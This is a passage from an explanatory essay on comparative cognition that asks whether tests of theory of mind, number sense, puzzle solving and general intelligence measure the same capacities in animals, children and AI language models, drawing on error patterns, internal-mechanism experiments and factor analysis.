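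The argument for several capacities is that different kinds of subject find different tests hard, whereas they should all find the same ones hard if the tests differed only in difficulty. Apes do better on tests that track where they look than on tests that require a choice. Zimmer reports that early studies of autistic adults found the opposite pattern. The adults answered spoken questions correctly, but their eye movements did not anticipate what a mistaken person would do. Later studies gave mixed results. Dowker and Frye (2025), in *Theory of mind in relation to other cognitive abilities, volume II*, note that researchers still disagree about whether theory of mind is a single capacity even in people. The capacity may also be broader than belief, since Sahin and colleagues found that two language models use much of the same internal machinery for false beliefs, outdated photographs and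 variables in computer code.

Opposite gaps are only suggestive while the looking measures are so unreliable. Someone who thinks the tests measure a single capacity can also explain the gaps by saying that different subjects find different demands hard, but they have to name those demands in advance, as with any appeal to test format. Until someone does so and is proved right, it is safer to treat the tests as measuring two or three related capacities: registering what another has witnessed, using that to guide one's own action, and representing a belief as something that can be false. The evidence for the first in apes is fairly good. The evidence for the third is good only in subjects that can talk about beliefs, and in language models it may also reflect their training text.

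Researchers could adapt the barrier test to reduce that worry. Ullman's bag test relied on the word "transparent", which is common in the text models are trained on. A researcher could instead invent a material, use a game to show the model whether a player behind the material can see the room, and then move another character behind it. Two copies of the model would receive the same final scene after different games, just as Kano's apes watched the same film after different experiences with a barrier.

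## What errors and internal mechanisms add to test scores

The mistakes that children, apes and models make on the different false-belief tests can help show how they reach their answers, which their scores alone do not show. Two processes that produce the same right answers often fail on different test items.

Suppose an animal sees two jars of tokens, some of which it can exchange for food. The experimenter takes a token from each jar in a closed hand, and the animal picks a hand. One jar holds 80 rewarding tokens and 20 worthless ones, and the other holds 20 and 80. An animal that compares the proportions will choose the first jar, and so will one that simply avoids the jar with more worthless tokens. If the first jar instead holds 80 rewarding and 40 worthless tokens, and the second holds 10 and 20, an animal that compares proportions will still choose the first jar, but one that avoids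 worthless tokens will choose the second. Bastos and Taylor report that great apes and kea, a New Zealand parrot, compare proportions in tasks like this, while capuchin monkeys seem to avoid the larger number of worthless objects.

### Signature testing

Taylor, Bastos and colleagues (2022), in *The signature-testing approach to mapping biological and artificial intelligences*, argue that researchers should concentrate on patterns of errors, limits and biases. They contrast this approach, signature testing, with the usual one, success testing, in which researchers check whether a subject can solve a problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition* defines a signature as any pattern of evidence that narrows down the possible explanations, and notes that some signatures narrow them much more than others.

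Several kinds of observation can provide a signature, including which items a subject gets wrong and its learning curve. A pupil who never borrows when subtracting can get the same mark as one who makes random slips, but his errors will all be on problems that require borrowing. A learning curve can help distinguish a subject that memorises answers, and has to start again with each new item, from one that has found a rule and can apply it at once.

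The direction of errors can also reveal a bias that a score of right or wrong would hide. Ruhr University Bochum (2023) describes an experiment in which jackdaws had to reproduce colours from memory. When they had to remember more, their answers became less precise and more biased, as people's do.

*Unlimited Associative Learning as a Null Hypothesis* argues that a powerful form of associative learning can explain success on all the standard tests of causal reasoning in animals. More successes on these tests would therefore not settle whether an animal reasons about causes.

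### Small and large numbers in students and guppies

Signature testing works well for number tasks because the competing explanations predict different failures. If an animal estimates quantities roughly, its accuracy should depend on the ratio between them (Weber's law), so 2 against 3 should be as hard as 4 against 6. The animal might instead track individual objects, which is exact but works only up to about four, or it might do both.

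| Process | 2 against 3 | 4 against 6 | 4 against 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rough estimates only | Hard | Equally hard | Easier |
| Tracking up to four objects only | Easy | Fails | Fails |
| Both | Easy | Hard | Easier |

*Evidence for Two Numerical Systems That Are Similar in Humans and Guppies* (Agrillo, Piffer and colleagues, 2012) compared 18 students with several hundred guppies. The students saw two groups of dots for 150 milliseconds each and chose the larger, while repeating "abc" so that they couldn't count. Guppies like to join the larger of two shoals, so the researchers put each fish between two shoals and measured how long it spent near each. Both species faced the same five ratios, in groups of up to four and in larger groups.

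With larger groups, the students became slower and less accurate as the two numbers got closer, and the guppies' preference for the larger shoal weakened. The ratio had no detectable effect on either species with groups of up to four. The guppies preferred three fish to two and eight to four, but showed no reliable preference for six over four. These results fit the last row of the table.

The pattern also helps to rule out the simpler explanation that guppies respond to the total area a shoal covers, which is difficult to control with live fish. Three fish cover about one and a half times the area of two, and six cover about one and a half times the area of four, so a guppy that relied on area alone should find the two choices equally hard.

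The evidence for the difference between small and large groups is weaker than it looks in the graph of results. At first, the difference was not significant at any single ratio, though the tests had little chance of detecting one. Agrillo and colleagues then tested 64 more adult animals on 2 against 3 or 4 against 6, and the difference became significant. Adding animals after a negative result increases the risk of a false positive.

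The signature can also vary within a species. Agrillo and colleagues cite one study in which rhesus monkeys chose between small numbers of apple slices as the last row predicts, and two in which the ratio affected their accuracy for both small and large numbers. *Ontogeny of Numerical Abilities in Fish* reports another pattern in human 12-month-olds, who picked the larger number of crackers when the choice was 2 or 3 but failed with 3 or 6, a much easier ratio. A signature therefore describes how a subject handles a particular task, and the same subject may use another process on a different task.

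Subjects with very different scores can show a similar pattern of accuracy. *Large Number Discrimination by Mosquitofish* reports that students were more accurate than mosquitofish on every comparison, but that accuracy in both groups changed in a similar way with the ratio between the two numbers. Overall scores would have shown the difference in accuracy but not this similarity.

### The matching prediction for models

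If a language model compares quantities by estimating them roughly, its accuracy should also depend on their ratio. It should be about as accurate on 20 against 30 as on 200 against 300. A model that compares the digits exactly should do well on both.

In *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, Cacioli (2026) therefore used questions that models couldn't answer just by comparing digits, such as whether "three dozen" is more than "twenty-eight". One small model, Llama-3-8B, needed a difference of about 20% to tell two numbers apart, which is in the human range. Another, Mistral-7B, did not show a human-like threshold. A more capable model might calculate the answer, and then the ratio effect should disappear. It would also disappear in people who had time to count, so its absence in a model is informative only if the test conditions allow people and models to use the same process.

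Llama's ratio effect is only weak evidence that it shares a number sense with people. Cacioli found that large numbers are much rarer than small ones in a sample of web text. A system that learns from such text can represent numbers efficiently by spacing small ones farther apart than large ones, so that 10 and 20 are about as far apart as 100 and 200. The ratio effect could therefore come from the statistics of language in the model and from evolution in fish.

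*NumerosityVLM* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave seven vision-language models 10,800 images containing between 1 and 100 objects and had them choose the right number from a list. Qwen3VL-4B and InternVL3-8B got almost the same score, 77.7% and 77.2%. But when Qwen was wrong, it was off by 25 objects on average, compared with 18 for InternVL. Their errors were about equally large relative to the true number, so Qwen's mistakes were probably on larger groups.

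The three weakest models averaged 21% and tended to repeat a few answers whatever the picture showed, whereas human estimates scatter around the true number. These models improved by 12 percentage points when the total area of the objects stayed constant. Fu and colleagues designed this condition to remove area as a clue to number, but it makes the size of each object a perfect clue. An object is 500 pixels wide when it appears alone and 50 pixels wide when it is one of 100. The models may have used size, or may just have seen the bigger objects more clearly.

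A researcher who compares enough patterns will find some that match. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* recommends that benchmark designers specify in advance which patterns should appear when they make the task harder, limit the subject's resources or remove part of the system. A match is then stronger evidence, because the prediction could have failed.

### ConceptARC-100

The earlier ConceptARC study used models' stated rules to find out how they solved grid puzzles. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) looked at how consistently models solved each puzzle and what happened inside the models. They wrote a program that generates puzzles from three parts: a layout of objects, a way of selecting some of them, and an action such as recolouring or moving them. They used it to build ConceptARC-100, a set of 1,600 new puzzles, 100 for each of ConceptARC's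 16 concepts. Each puzzle has three worked examples and ten test grids.

The best of the eight open-weight language models, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63.48% of the test grids. It solved at least one grid in 93.21% of the tasks, but all ten in only 23.17%. If it had either found the full rule for a task or failed completely, it would have solved all ten grids in about 63% of tasks. If its success on one grid had been unrelated to its success on the others, it would have done so in about 1%. The actual figure is between these, so on most tasks the model had a method that worked for some grids and failed for others.

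The language model may have found a rule that was only partly right. Mondorf and colleagues suspect that this happened with two much smaller models, which they trained directly on the puzzles. One of these, VARC, fully solved 2% of the tasks after training on three examples of each, and 58.3% after training on 24. Extra examples rule out many partial rules, so this result supports their explanation for VARC. They didn't give the language models 24 examples.

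Careless copying could also produce inconsistent results. A solver that always knew the rule but had a one-in-ten chance of miscopying each grid would solve all ten grids in only 35% of tasks (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). Where the errors fall could help distinguish careless copying from a partial rule. A partial rule should fail repeatedly on the grids where it differs from the right one, while copying errors should fall on different grids each time.

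The task format may also explain some of the differences in scores between concepts. Qwen got 83% on tasks about the centre of a grid and 33% on counting. In the original ConceptARC, the solver usually gives a count as a separate bar, but in the new version it has to draw coloured bars or stripes over the input grid. A low counting score may therefore be a poor measure of whether the model can count.

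Mondorf and colleagues recorded the models' internal activity just after the third example to see how they represented the tasks. They compared the activity for one task with the activity for two others, one that shared a label with it and one that didn't. By chance, the task with the same label would be closer 50% of the time. In the layer of Qwen where the grouping was strongest, it was closer 73.4% of the time when the label was the action, such as removing or moving objects, and 64.5% when the label was the ConceptARC concept. Visual similarity between the grids explained little of this. When the researchers compared only tasks with similar grids, the figure for actions was still 71.6%.

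The result gives reason to doubt that a score for "inside and outside" measures a distinct capacity in Qwen. Two tasks about inside and outside may have less in common for the model than two tasks about recolouring. But 64.5% is well above chance, and the two sets of labels overlap because eight of the 16 concepts, such as copying, are actions.

The study also didn't test how people group the puzzles on their own. One person assigned the intended concept to 96.75% of the tasks, but chose from a list of the 16 concepts. People who sorted the puzzles freely might also put all the recolouring tasks together. If they did, people and models would be similar in this respect, and the benchmark's labels would not describe very well how either groups the tasks.

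Mondorf and colleagues also point out that they found only a correlation between a model's internal activity and the type of task. To find out whether the model uses the grouping, a researcher would have to change the activity and see whether the answer changes.

### Swapping activity between two stories

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, did this for stories about what people believe. A language model processes text in layers. At each layer it has a long list of numbers for every token, which it uses to compute the next layer. A researcher can copy a list from one run into another and see whether the answer changes.

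Here is a simplified version of their main example. In story A, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. In story B, Carla first fills the cup with tea, and then Bob fills the bottle with water. After each story, the model has to say what Carla believes the cup contains. The right answers are coffee for A and tea for B. The experiment has four steps:

1. Run the model on story B and save its activity at one layer, at the last token before the answer.
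2. Run the model on story A, but replace its activity at the same layer and token with the saved activity.
3. Let the model finish, and record its answer.
4. Repeat this for every layer and for 80 pairs of stories.

In Llama-3-70B, replacing the activity after layer 56 with activity from story B changed the answer from coffee to tea. The model had already retrieved the drink by that point, so the replacement only copied story B's answer. The same replacement between layers 34 and 52 changed the answer to beer.

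Prakash and colleagues hypothesized that the model first works out the position of the answer and only later looks up the word. The answer to story B is tea, the first drink in that story. When the researchers copied the model's middle-layer activations from story B into its run on story A, the model answered beer, as they had predicted. Beer is the first drink in story A but the wrong answer to both stories. If the activations had carried the drink itself instead of its position, the model would have answered tea.

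Other swaps showed where the position came from. The model marks the characters and objects by their order in the story, then attaches the marks for Carla and the cup to the word "coffee". When the question mentions Carla and the cup, the model matches their marks to the ones on "coffee". Prakash and colleagues call this a lookback.

A similar process handles what the characters can see. If Carla can't observe Bob, the right answer to a question about what she believes is in his bottle is "unknown". The researchers replaced some of the model's activity with activity from a story in which she could observe him. Up to about layer 23, replacing the activity at the sentence about who sees whom could change the answer. After layer 31, replacing it at the question could do so. Between those layers, neither replacement worked alone, but both together did. This fits the lookback hypothesis, because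 the sentence and the question would each hold half of a matching pair.

These experiments are good evidence that the model passed by using a method that works for different names and drinks, not by associating Carla with coffee or remembering a familiar story. But the method is a general way of recording which things go together, which fits Sahin and colleagues' finding that models use much of the same machinery for beliefs, old photographs and variables in code. Whether it counts as tracking beliefs depends on whether the construct requires anything specific to minds.

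The stories are also easier than Sally and Anne in one respect, because a character who misses an event usually has no belief about it, while Sally has a definite false belief. Prakash and colleagues report that the mechanism also appears in BigToM, another set of stories about beliefs. They examined only stories the model had answered correctly, so the results do not explain its failures.

Researchers can't swap a person's brain activity between two runs of a task, so they can't compare the model's mechanism directly with a human one. They could instead predict which errors the mechanism would cause and check whether people make them too. In a story with ten characters, a model that finds characters by their order might confuse those who appear next to each other, while people might be more likely to confuse characters with similar names or roles. If both made the same errors, that would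 be some evidence of a similar process.

### Information that a model contains but does not use

Researchers often study a model's internal activity by training a probe, a simple program that reads some property from that activity. Fu and colleagues found that a probe could read the number of objects from an early stage of the models' visual processing. The models' answers still differed widely, and the differences seemed to arise mainly in the part that produces language.

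A model may be able to use the same information for one kind of answer but not another. In *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models* (2026), models trained on pictures of up to 49 objects could judge whether a picture of 50 to 99 objects matched a list in number, but they could not name the number. Naming it is an auxiliary demand if the test is meant to measure a sense of quantity, but if the test is meant to measure counting, these models lacked part of that capacity.

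Cacioli's study shows that a pattern found in a model's internal activity can mislead about what the model can do. Both of the study's main models represented numbers, durations and distances on a compressed scale, but they did no better than chance when comparing two durations or two distances. For numbers, the scale was clearest in the later layers. Yet shifting the activity there along the direction that encoded size affected the answers only 1.2 times as much as shifting it in a random direction, compared with 4.1 times as much in early layers, where the scale was least clear. The later layers may still use the scale in a way that this kind of shift does not disturb.

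Interventions can mislead too. Makelov and colleagues (2024, cited by Millière and Rathkopf) showed that changing a narrow part of a model's activity can alter its answer through a normally inactive pathway. Prakash and colleagues reduced this risk by replacing all the activity at a token as well as just the narrow part they thought mattered. The two replacements gave similar results.

Asking the model to explain its answer is easier, but the reasons it gives may not be the real ones. A model could explain that Carla must believe the cup contains coffee because she filled it. This is a good reason, but it leaves out the order of the drinks, which the swaps showed was part of how the model found the answer. In the ConceptARC study, the same model often produced different kinds of rule for the same puzzle across repeated runs.

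Researchers also don't know how far the study of mechanisms can go. Prakash and colleagues hope that it may one day fully uncover the algorithms behind such capacities. But Jack Lindsey of Anthropic writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proven difficult, and that his team is moving from that goal to safety work that can produce benefits within 18 months. For now, researchers can explain parts of how a model performs simple tasks, which may be enough to rule out a particular alternative way of solving them.

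### Mechanistic chauvinism

Even if researchers found a model's whole mechanism and it was nothing like the human one, the model might still have the capacity. Millière and Rathkopf warn against mechanistic chauvinism, the assumption that any substantial difference from the human strategy shows that a model's solution isn't general. A model with a general method of addition can add, even if no person adds that way, whereas one that looks up sums in a memorised table can't, because it will fail on new numbers.

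They accept that researchers have to start from human capacities, which are the best known, but they think the human version should guide the search without becoming a requirement. If the definition of a capacity included its physical basis in the brain, it would rule out computers without any experiment.

This argument is convincing about whether a model has a capacity, but it does not settle whether a test measures the same capacity in a model as in people. On the causal reading of sameness, a different process can matter even when it is general. A teacher who sees that a child can add may expect her to find subtraction fairly easy, because of how children learn arithmetic. A model might add equally well by a method that has no connection with subtraction. Its score would measure addition well but would not support the same prediction.

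Whether two mechanisms are too different also depends on the level of detail at which they are compared. A person and a model may both keep a record of who saw what, even though the person uses neurons and the model uses lists of numbers. The useful level is the one at which a difference changes what the subject will do in the situations the researcher cares about. A strange mechanism is therefore a reason to look for unfamiliar errors, and it counts against the subject having the capacity only if those errors appear.

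Researchers have not required animals to have a human-like mechanism. Agrillo and colleagues concluded that guppies and students have similar number systems without tracing how either brain compares two groups. Evidence for a capacity in animals generally gets stronger as researchers rule out more of the plausible alternatives, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The entry also describes "anthropofabulation", the philosopher Cameron Buckner's term for judging animals against an inflated idea of human thinking. Critics could make the same mistake with models, so one who dismisses a model for relying on the order of events in a story should first check whether people do so too.

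The same behaviour can be stronger evidence of a mechanism shared with humans in an animal than in a model. Humans and chimpanzees had a common ancestor six to eight million years ago, so a shared pattern of errors may well come from a shared mechanism. That argument is weaker for distant relatives. Scrub jays and cuttlefish both seem to remember what they ate, where and when, but their lineages separated more than 550 million years ago, and each may have evolved the ability independently. Language models have no common ancestor with people, and they learn from human writing, so a model might reproduce a human bias because its training text describes that bias or contains many examples of it.

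An advantage of testing models is that researchers can rerun them and change their internal activity exactly. When such a change could rule out another plausible way the model produced its answers, it is reasonable to expect researchers to try it. It would be unfair to require a complete account of the model's mechanism, since nobody has one for a guppy or a student.

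## What a battery or a total score measures in different minds

Researchers usually study errors and mechanisms one task at a time. Many also give the same subjects a battery, a set of tests of different abilities, and combine the results into a single score such as an IQ. The meaning of that score depends on how results on the separate tests correlate, and these correlations may differ between people, animals and AI models.

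### Extracting a general factor

In the early twentieth century the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on some mental tests usually did well on others. He explained this by proposing a latent variable, the general factor or *g*, that influences performance on every test.

To see how researchers extract it, suppose that scores on three tests have these correlations: vocabulary and arithmetic 0.72, vocabulary and puzzles 0.63, arithmetic and puzzles 0.56. If one factor explains them all, and every test has a standard deviation of 1, the correlation between two tests equals the product of their loadings. The loading of vocabulary is therefore:

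√(0.72 × 0.63 / 0.56) = 0.9

The same calculation gives 0.8 for arithmetic and 0.7 for puzzles. Squaring a loading gives the share of a test's variance that the factor explains, so the factor explains 81%, 64% and 49% of the variance in the three tests, or 65% on average. In people, according to *A Modular Mind?*, the figure is usually about 40%.

Checking the model requires a fourth test. If that test's loading is 0.6, it should correlate at 0.54, 0.48 and 0.42 with the other three. A much higher correlation with puzzles would suggest a second factor. To decide how many factors to keep, researchers often use parallel analysis, which keeps only the factors that explain more variance than factors extracted from random numbers.

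A general factor does not have to come from a single ability. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson pointed out in 1916 that many small, unrelated skills could produce the same correlations. Suppose there are a thousand such skills, all equally important, and the three tests draw on a random 81%, 64% and 49% of them. Vocabulary and arithmetic will then share about 52% of all the skills, and their expected correlation is 0.52 / √(0.81 × 0.64) = 0.72, as before. The other two correlations are also unchanged.

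The factor also depends on differences between subjects, so researchers can't find it by running a single language model repeatedly. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* therefore calls *g* a feature of a population rather than a measure of how general any one subject's abilities are.

### Individuals, species and models

Correlations across individuals can differ greatly from correlations across groups. Here are invented scores for memory and counting in three species, with four animals each.

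| Species | Memory and counting scores of the four animals | Averages |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 and 1, 1 and 3, 3 and 1, 3 and 3 | 2 and 2 |
| B | 5 and 5, 5 and 7, 7 and 5, 7 and 7 | 6 and 6 |
| C | 9 and 9, 9 and 11, 11 and 9, 11 and 11 | 10 and 10 |

Within each species the correlation is zero, because animals with good memories are no better at counting than the rest. But the species averages correlate perfectly. Across all twelve animals, the variance of each score is 11.67 and the covariance is 10.67, so the correlation is 10.67 / 11.67 = 0.91. A researcher who pooled the animals would find a strong general factor that does not exist in any of the species. This factor might reflect brain size, or how well each species can see the apparatus.

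The opposite can also happen. Within every species, healthier animals might do better at both tasks, even if one species has better memory and another is better at counting.

Schubiger and colleagues report that primate species with larger brains tend to score higher across many tasks, but that evidence for a general factor among individuals of the same primate species is mixed. For other animals, *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)* cites experiments in which one factor explained 38–43% of the variance in mice, and a study of song sparrows that needed two factors.

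AI models differ for other reasons. Developers choose each model's size, training data and training time, and newer models tend to be better at nearly everything. Scores on different tests may therefore correlate across models from several years because newer models do better on most of them, somewhat as shoe size correlated with reading among the children of different ages.

### Children and apes on the same battery

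In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007), Herrmann, Call and colleagues gave the 16 tasks of the Primate Cognition Test Battery to 105 children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. Ten tasks covered the physical world, including space, quantities and causes. The other six were social, such as copying a solution or following someone's gaze. The researchers reasoned that the children, who were too young for school, should lead on both kinds of task if people just have more general intelligence than apes, but mainly on the social tasks if people have instead evolved special skills for learning from others.

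| | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Social tasks | 74% | 33–36% | 33–36% |

The results fit the second prediction. They don't show that children are better at social tasks than at physical ones, because a guess is more likely to be correct on some tasks than on others. A subject who scores 68% when choosing between two cups may have known the answer on only 36% of trials and guessed on the rest. With three cups, the same score could mean the subject knew the answer on 52% of trials. Some tasks could not be passed by guessing at all.

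Despite their identical physical scores, the chimpanzees and children also differed on individual tasks. The chimpanzees were better at tracking a reward as its container changed places, adding quantities and using a stick to reach food. The children were better at object permanence and at three tasks that required judging causes before acting. The chimpanzees could have scored higher than the children on a battery with more tool use and fewer causal judgements.

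The children had a large and consistent lead on the social tasks, but species may not be the only reason. The children interacted with a member of their own species and had a parent in the room. They came from a German city, while the apes lived in sanctuaries in Africa and Indonesia. *The mismeasure of ape social cognition* argues that researchers making such comparisons almost never control for how they select subjects, and rarely use even similar procedures.

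The social total may also mean different things in the two species. *The Structure of Individual Differences in the Cognitive Abilities* analysed the correlations among 15 tasks in 106 chimpanzees and 105 children. Both species had a factor for spatial tasks. The children also had a physical factor and a social factor, while the chimpanzees had only one other factor, so the social tasks formed a separate dimension only in the children. In the terms used for human tests, this is a failure at the configural step. Low scores may be partly responsible, since they limit how strongly tasks can correlate.

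*Individual Differences in Great Ape Cognition Across Time and Domains* (Bohn, Völter and colleagues, 2026) gives further reason to doubt that apes have a single social ability. The researchers gave six tasks to 48 great apes in ten sessions over a year and a half, and added the same animals' results on other tasks. Scores on the nonsocial tasks correlated substantially with each other, but scores on the social tasks did not correlate with them or with one another. The apes came from four species, so the nonsocial correlations could have arisen as in the invented table. That is less likely, because stable differences between individuals predicted performance better than group differences did.

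### Testing the animal tests

Völter, Tinklenberg and colleagues (2018) argue in *Comparative psychometrics* that researchers need to know which abilities vary between individual animals before they can explain how those abilities evolved. They looked at tasks meant to measure inhibitory control, the ability to hold back a tempting response, and found no clear pattern of correlation between them. An animal that resists reaching straight for food behind a transparent barrier may be no better than others at resisting a different temptation.

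One recommended approach is to find tasks with characteristic limits or errors, check that individual differences are reliable, and then give a battery that measures several abilities by several methods. Suppose researchers test memory and inhibition, each once with cups and once on a touchscreen. If the tasks measure the intended abilities, scores on the cup memory task should correlate more with scores on the touchscreen memory task than with scores on the cup inhibition task. If the two cup tasks correlate most, the scores may mainly reflect how well the animals handle cups.

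*The structure of executive functions in preschool children and chimpanzees* later put this proposal into practice. The researchers gave 185 preschoolers and 55 chimpanzees three nonverbal tasks each for working memory, inhibition and attention shifting. Tasks for the same function were not noticeably more closely related than tasks for different functions. The researchers could not determine whether one, two or three factors best explained the results in either species.

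Schubiger and colleagues found that researchers had rarely evaluated the validity or repeatability of animal tests. Tamarins' scores from different sessions correlated only weakly. Chimpanzees that repeated 13 tasks of the primate battery after two years performed about as well overall as before, and a review of 25 species found that animals' performance was generally repeatable. But repeatable scores can still reflect something other than the intended capacity. Bold chimpanzees and orangutans did better on some physical tasks in the original study, and boldness could produce both stable scores and correlations between tasks.

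The battery has also given some surprising rankings. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012) found in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* that 18 macaques and baboons scored largely like apes. Lemurs did too, while parrots were near chance on most tasks, although parrots had passed similar tests before. Schubiger and colleagues attribute these results to the tasks. Nearly every primate did well at remembering which cups held food, and only apes could use the stick, so neither task could separate most of the species. Animals may also guess instead of thinking when a guess is right half the time. Marmosets, for example, did better on a memory task with nine containers than with two.

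Whether a general factor appears at all can depend on which tasks are in the battery. *Intra-individual variation in performance on novel variants of similar tasks* tested 31 birds on nine tasks and analysed all 84 possible sets of six. A significant single factor appeared in only 14 of them. The sample was small for factor analysis, but a team that happened to use one of those 14 sets could have reported general intelligence in the species.

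### One factor in 156 models

General factors in AI models are much stronger. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) analysed the scores of 156 language models on ten common benchmarks. Parallel analysis supported one factor, which explained 75% of the variance, and every benchmark loaded above 0.76 on it.

The 75% could reflect a common ability, such as keeping track of a long argument, that helps on every benchmark. It could also reflect overlapping content, as in Thomson's example. Haznitrama and colleagues take the high loadings as a sign that many benchmarks measure the same thing. A third possibility is that larger and better-trained models improve at many separate skills at once. The 75% is also not evidence that models have more general minds than people, because a sample that mixes very weak and very strong models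 will have higher correlations, as with the pooled animals.

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, tried to separate a model's capability from its size, measured as its number of parameters (the values it learns in training). He used size to predict the scores of 4,395 openly available models on 19 reasoning tasks, then correlated the parts of the scores that size did not predict. The average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, so size accounts for some of the correlation, but much of it remains. Differences in training could explain some of the rest, since two models with the same number of parameters may have learned from very different amounts and kinds of data.

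Kearns argues that the general factor is best explained as a stand-in for size. In an ordinary factor analysis, one factor explained 72% of the variance the tasks shared. In his own model, which includes size, the three largest factors explained 41%, 36% and 14%. But his model also lets scores rise with capability along an S-shaped curve instead of a straight line. When he used the curve without size, the factors explained almost the same shares, 41%, 37% and 14%. So the curve, not the adjustment for size, seems to have broken up the dominant factor.

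He also tested how well his capability estimates predicted scores on a task left out of the analysis. The average error was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for a rival method. The difference was not statistically significant, and about 70% of it came from one of the 19 tasks. An experiment would be more informative than another analysis of existing scores. For example, developers could train models of equal size with and without extra mathematics and see whether the extra training also improves reading.

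### Clinical tests

Researchers have given AI models several test batteries designed for people. An early example is *Age against the machine*, which Dayan, Uliel and Koplewitz published in the Christmas issue of the *BMJ* in 2024. They gave leading chatbots the Montreal Cognitive Assessment, a short screening test for dementia scored out of 30, where 26 or more counts as normal. ChatGPT 4o scored 26, ChatGPT 4 and Claude 25, and Gemini 1.0 16. All of them did badly on visual and spatial tasks such as drawing a clock. They reported signs of mild cognitive impairment in almost all the chatbots and noted that "older" chatbots tended to do worse, as older patients do.

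The low marks revealed weaknesses that mattered for anyone hoping to use those chatbots in medicine. But the diagnosis does not apply to them, because the cutoff of 26 comes from studies of healthy and impaired people. When a patient who used to draw clocks easily fails to draw one, that can be a sign of disease. The chatbots had not lost any ability, and older models do worse than newer ones because developers have since built better models.

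Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten newer models adapted versions of three tests used by neuropsychologists. One tested spatial working memory by having the subject open boxes to find hidden tokens while avoiding boxes already known to be empty. The models received a record of all their earlier moves, so they didn't need to remember them. The researchers also gave this record to their 11 human participants, whose average score rose from 0.90 to 0.98 out of 1. This is a useful control because it shows how people do under the models' conditions.

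With the record, several models still scored near zero on the hard version with pictures. Haznitrama and colleagues conclude that people struggle to remember information while models struggle to use it. However, GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when text accompanied the pictures. The text contained no new information about the boxes, so GPT-5's difficulty may have been in reading the pictures.

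### A definition of general intelligence

The most ambitious use of a human battery is *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025), which defines artificial general intelligence as matching the range and level of abilities of a well-educated adult. It bases its choice of abilities on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification that psychologists developed from factor analyses of human test scores. Ten areas each count for 10% of the total score: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%.

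The definition is more precise than most, and it makes gaps easy to see. For example, GPT-5 had full marks in mathematics and zero for storing long-term memories. But the theory of human abilities may not divide up models' abilities correctly. Kearns describes a 2024 study by David Ilić and Gilles Gignac, who tried to sort the benchmark scores of 591 models into factors from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory. They could not get an acceptable fit. They found a general factor and one that mixed reading and writing with specialist knowledge.

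Hendrycks and colleagues could reply that they use the theory as a checklist. A list of things an educated adult can do is still a reasonable standard even if the items don't form the same factors in models, just as a driving test can cover parking and road signs whether or not scores on the two correlate. The weights then reflect a judgment about what matters, and someone else could reasonably give reasoning more than a tenth of the total.

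A checklist drawn from human factor analysis may leave out skills that nearly all adults share, just as the critical thinking test leaves out counting because its designers assume that everyone can do it. One such skill is telling one's own earlier remarks from someone else's, which a model might fail to do.

### What an IQ borrows from people

An IQ states how far a score is from the average of a reference group, usually people of the same age:

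IQ = 100 + 15 × (score − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose people average 30 points on a test, with a standard deviation of 5. A model that scores 40 gets an IQ of 130, at about the 98th percentile of people. If AI models average 36 with a standard deviation of 4, the same score would be an "IQ" of 115 among models. Both numbers correctly describe where the score falls within a group, but we can't tell from either one what the test measures in the model.

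A total IQ also depends on how strongly abilities correlate in people. Suppose a subject scores 130 on each of two subtests that correlate at 0.5. The sum is 60 points above average, and its standard deviation is 15 × √(2 + 2 × 0.5) ≈ 26, so the total IQ is about 135. The total is higher than either score because few people do so well on both subtests. If the subtests correlated at 0.9, as they might among models, the total would be about 131.

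These human correlations make an IQ useful. A psychologist who learns that a child has an IQ of 130 can expect her to do well on many tasks that weren't in the test. For a model, someone has to check that expectation by testing other models or by testing the model on the tasks themselves.

### Totals and profiles

A profile reports each ability separately, so it keeps the differences that a total averages away. For example, across ten models, the average of three tests used by Haznitrama and colleagues correlated at 0.86 with an average of standard benchmarks. But scores on one part, picture puzzles in the style of Raven's matrices, correlated at only 0.09 with the same benchmarks. Ten models are too few for precise estimates, but someone choosing a model for work with diagrams would need the separate score.

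A total score can lose information that matters even when two abilities are almost perfectly correlated. In *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, Paquin and Jain (2026) analysed 1,000 models' answers to MMLU, a benchmark of 14,042 multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. They estimated that ability in science and mathematics correlated at 0.965 with ability in the other subjects. Yet a user who picked the top 50 models by total score would miss about 11 of the 50 best at science and mathematics. The strongest models have similar totals, so small differences between subjects can change their order.

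Paquin and Jain also conclude that the total mainly measures factual recall rather than reasoning. The evidence for this is weaker, because the wording features they used to separate recall from reasoning explained less than 4% of the differences in difficulty between questions. Their recommendation to report separate scores does not depend on this conclusion.

Separate scores are less reliable than the total because each is based on fewer questions. If a model gets 80% of 400 questions right, its total score has a standard error of 2 percentage points. If the questions cover four abilities equally, the score for an ability with the same success rate has a standard error of 4 points, so a gap of 5 points between two abilities could easily be chance.
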